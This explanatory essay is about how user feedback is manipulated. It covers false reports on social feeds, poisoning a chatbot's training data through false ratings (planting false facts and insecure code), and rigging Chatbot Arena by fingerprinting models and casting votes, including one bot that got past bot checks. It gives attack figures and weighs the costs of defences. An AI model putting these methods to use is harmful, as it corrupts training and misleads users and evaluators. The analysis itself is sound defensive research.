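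X's current value formula weights predictions, not counts of presses, but a false "not interested" press can still affect other people's feeds because the prediction model trains on it. The published weights don't show how many coordinated presses it would take to affect those feeds.

Users suspect such campaigns. Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *When Users Control the Algorithms*, collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm. In one, a user complained that someone was trying to get accounts suspended by reporting role-play containing words like "kill" as real threats. The tweets are evidence only of what users believed, and the people who wrote them were probably more technically minded than most Twitter users.

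### Users who steer their own feeds

Many people adjust their behaviour to influence what they see next, without trying to harm anyone. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 750 participants and a music player the researchers had built. Participants who read that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The researchers controlled the recommendations, so the difference came from what participants believed about the algorithm.

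Nearly half of the participants said they did something similar on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want too much of it later. Others kept separate accounts for different moods.

This feedback is strategic but not necessarily misleading. Someone who skips a guilty-pleasure song is showing the platform what they want from their feed, which may be a better guide to what to recommend than their impulse to listen. But the platform can't tell whether a skip means "I don't like this" or "I don't want more of this". The meaning of a signal can also change when users learn how much it counts. If a platform announces that likes now matter more, users may give likes to different things, and a model trained on their old behaviour will then predict less accurately.

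People also try to influence what others see. In a survey of 100 users, 32 said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to do this (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 2025). *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared posts to counter what they saw as the suppression of marginalised groups.

Fedorova and colleagues show mathematically that such campaigns can improve recommendations. A recommender with little data on a minority's tastes may show its members whatever is popular. If some majority users deliberately interact with a niche item, the recommender can learn enough to show it to the people who want it. Too little interaction has no effect, and too much causes the recommender to classify the majority users as members of the minority. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, 80%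 of the readers who mainly liked popular books also added niche ones. Recommendations for the niche readers improved, and overall accuracy barely changed. Real campaigns would rarely recruit so many people, but the result is a reason not to treat all coordination as an attack.

### False votes in a chatbot's training data

When a developer trains a chatbot on user ratings, false votes can change what it tells other users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed in simulations that one ordinary user could cause such a change. The attacker could write requests and rate responses, but could not edit the responses or the training data. The researchers mixed the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly with KTO. In the main tests, the attacker rated 200 of the 2,000 responses.

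Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented creature over a correct one 5% of the time, and afterwards up to 65% of the time. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

False facts were much harder to plant in answers to open questions. Up to 2,000 false votes had no effect, and in a preliminary test with 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, the false facts appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits spread more easily, appearing in 60% of the model's solutions to open coding tasks. The reported figures were much lower with DPO than with KTO, at 11% for choices between two answers and 5% for open questions, although Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable.

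The number of false votes mattered more than their share. A hundred false votes among 10,000 ordinary ratings still led the model to choose the false financial news 73% of the time, probably because the ordinary ratings were about other subjects and so did not contradict the false claim. Many honest users therefore give little protection on subjects that few of them ask about.

Training on a random sample of ratings would reduce the number of false votes that reach the training data. If a developer used one rating in a thousand, an average of 0.2 of an attacker's 200 votes would be included. Oversampling a rare signal has the opposite effect. Hearts were about 100 times as common in Meta's training data as in real use, so any false hearts would have been overrepresented by the same factor.

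The researchers trained only small open models and did not filter the votes. They also tested whether GPT-5, a commercial model, would write the content an attacker wanted to reward. It did so in 43% of 150 attempts, but they did not train it on false votes. They could not assess any safeguards companies may have, and they report no case of such an attack on a deployed chatbot.

### Rigging a public leaderboard

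Researchers have studied vote manipulation in more detail on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots. A user writes a request, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that people can't simply support a favourite. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Hiding the models' names from voters does little to prevent targeted voting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes, raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 false votes. Because the site picks each pair of models at random, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 requests to meet the chosen model often enough. Random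 selection also makes surveys harder to manipulate.

An attacker doesn't have to wait for the chosen model to appear. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that the formula calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the chosen model's rank. In their simulations, 20,000 false votes raised a model by about ten places when the attacker voted on every pair, but only about four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the model. The model rose by five or six places even when it never appeared in the attacker's pairs.

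*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* and the study by Min and colleagues used only simulated votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a small test on the live site, in which a program got past the bot checks and cast 100 votes, all ties to avoid distorting the rankings. The test shows that a program could cast votes, but not that thousands of automated votes would have gone unnoticed. As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a careful attacker would imitate ordinary voters.

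### What the defences cost honest users

**Caps per account** force an attacker to obtain more accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of requests or votes, $m$ is the most that one account can make, and the other terms are the costs of an account, of an action and of the software that recognises models. The software cost about 440 dollars. If accounts cost one dollar each, making 206,000 requests would take 2,060 dollars' worth of accounts with a cap of 100, and 20,600 dollars' worth with a cap of 10. Requiring a phone number makes accounts more expensive, and puzzles that are hard for bots make each action more expensive.

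Honest users may behave differently once they have to log in, and a cap set at the median user's activity, one option the study suggests, would restrict about half of them. A cap on reports would also affect people who are being harassed and have a lot to report, and it would do little against a large group of real people who each send a few false complaints.

**Trust scores** give more weight to people whose earlier feedback proved reliable. Facebook began rating users from zero to one because some were falsely reporting news stories as untrue, according to *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, a 2018 Washington Post story in the South China Morning Post. Facebook said in a statement quoted by Boing Boing that someone's reports may count for more if fact-checkers have confirmed an earlier one. Cunningham and colleagues write that a platform can use these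 scores to decide whether to demote a reported item at once or send it to a human reviewer.

Trusting users based on their track records works for claims that someone can check, but nobody can check whether a user enjoyed a video. If a platform instead trusts people who usually agree with the majority, it discounts feedback from honest users with unusual tastes. New users have no track record, and an attacker can build a good one before misusing it.

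**Requiring agreement among dissimilar users** makes it harder for one faction to control the result. Twitter's Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts, favours notes that people on opposing sides rate as helpful. Suppose 10,000 people in each of two political camps see a post, and 500 in one camp and 10 in the other report it. The overall report rate is 2.55%, but a platform that uses the lower of the two camps' rates gets 0.1%, so the larger group's reports have almost no effect.

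The same rule can also lead the platform to ignore complaints from a minority. If the post contains an insult that only members of a small religious group recognise, 5% of them might report it while only 0.1% of other viewers do, and the platform would ignore their reports just as it ignored the campaign. Agreement across groups is therefore better suited to judging whether a note is helpful than to detecting harassment, and it has little relevance to personal taste.

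**Outlier filtering** removes votes or voters that look abnormal. In tests by Min and colleagues, temporarily ignoring anyone who cast 100 identical votes in a row removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. Statistically comparing votes with normal voting patterns caught some subtler attacks but mostly missed attackers who mixed in ordinary votes. Chatbot Arena could publish a slightly altered ranking to catch people whose votes copy it, but the ranking would then be less accurate for everyone.

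Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong favourite. The strictest setting discarded any vote against a model expected to win more than 70% of the time, but their attacks still raised the chosen model by six or seven places. The filter would also distort the results of honest voting. If 75% of people prefer one model and 25% the other, it would throw away every new vote from the 25%, and the favourite would appear to win every time.

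**A trusted panel** is a group of people whom the platform has recruited and identified. The platform can keep their ratings out of training and use them to check the public's. If public ratings of a feed fall by ten points while those of a randomly recruited panel of 1,000 stay level, something is probably wrong with the public ratings, because the panel's margin of error is only about three points. Using the panel only to detect such problems doesn't exclude anyone's ratings.

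But panels are expensive and too small to check every video. A group that makes up 1% of users would have about ten members in a panel of 1,000, too few to tell whether an unusual rating from that group is honest. Known raters may also judge differently from ordinary users, so replacing public votes with theirs would bring back the problem with paid annotators. For a chatbot, a panel could instead look at subjects that suddenly attracted many ratings and compare the model's answers from before and after training.
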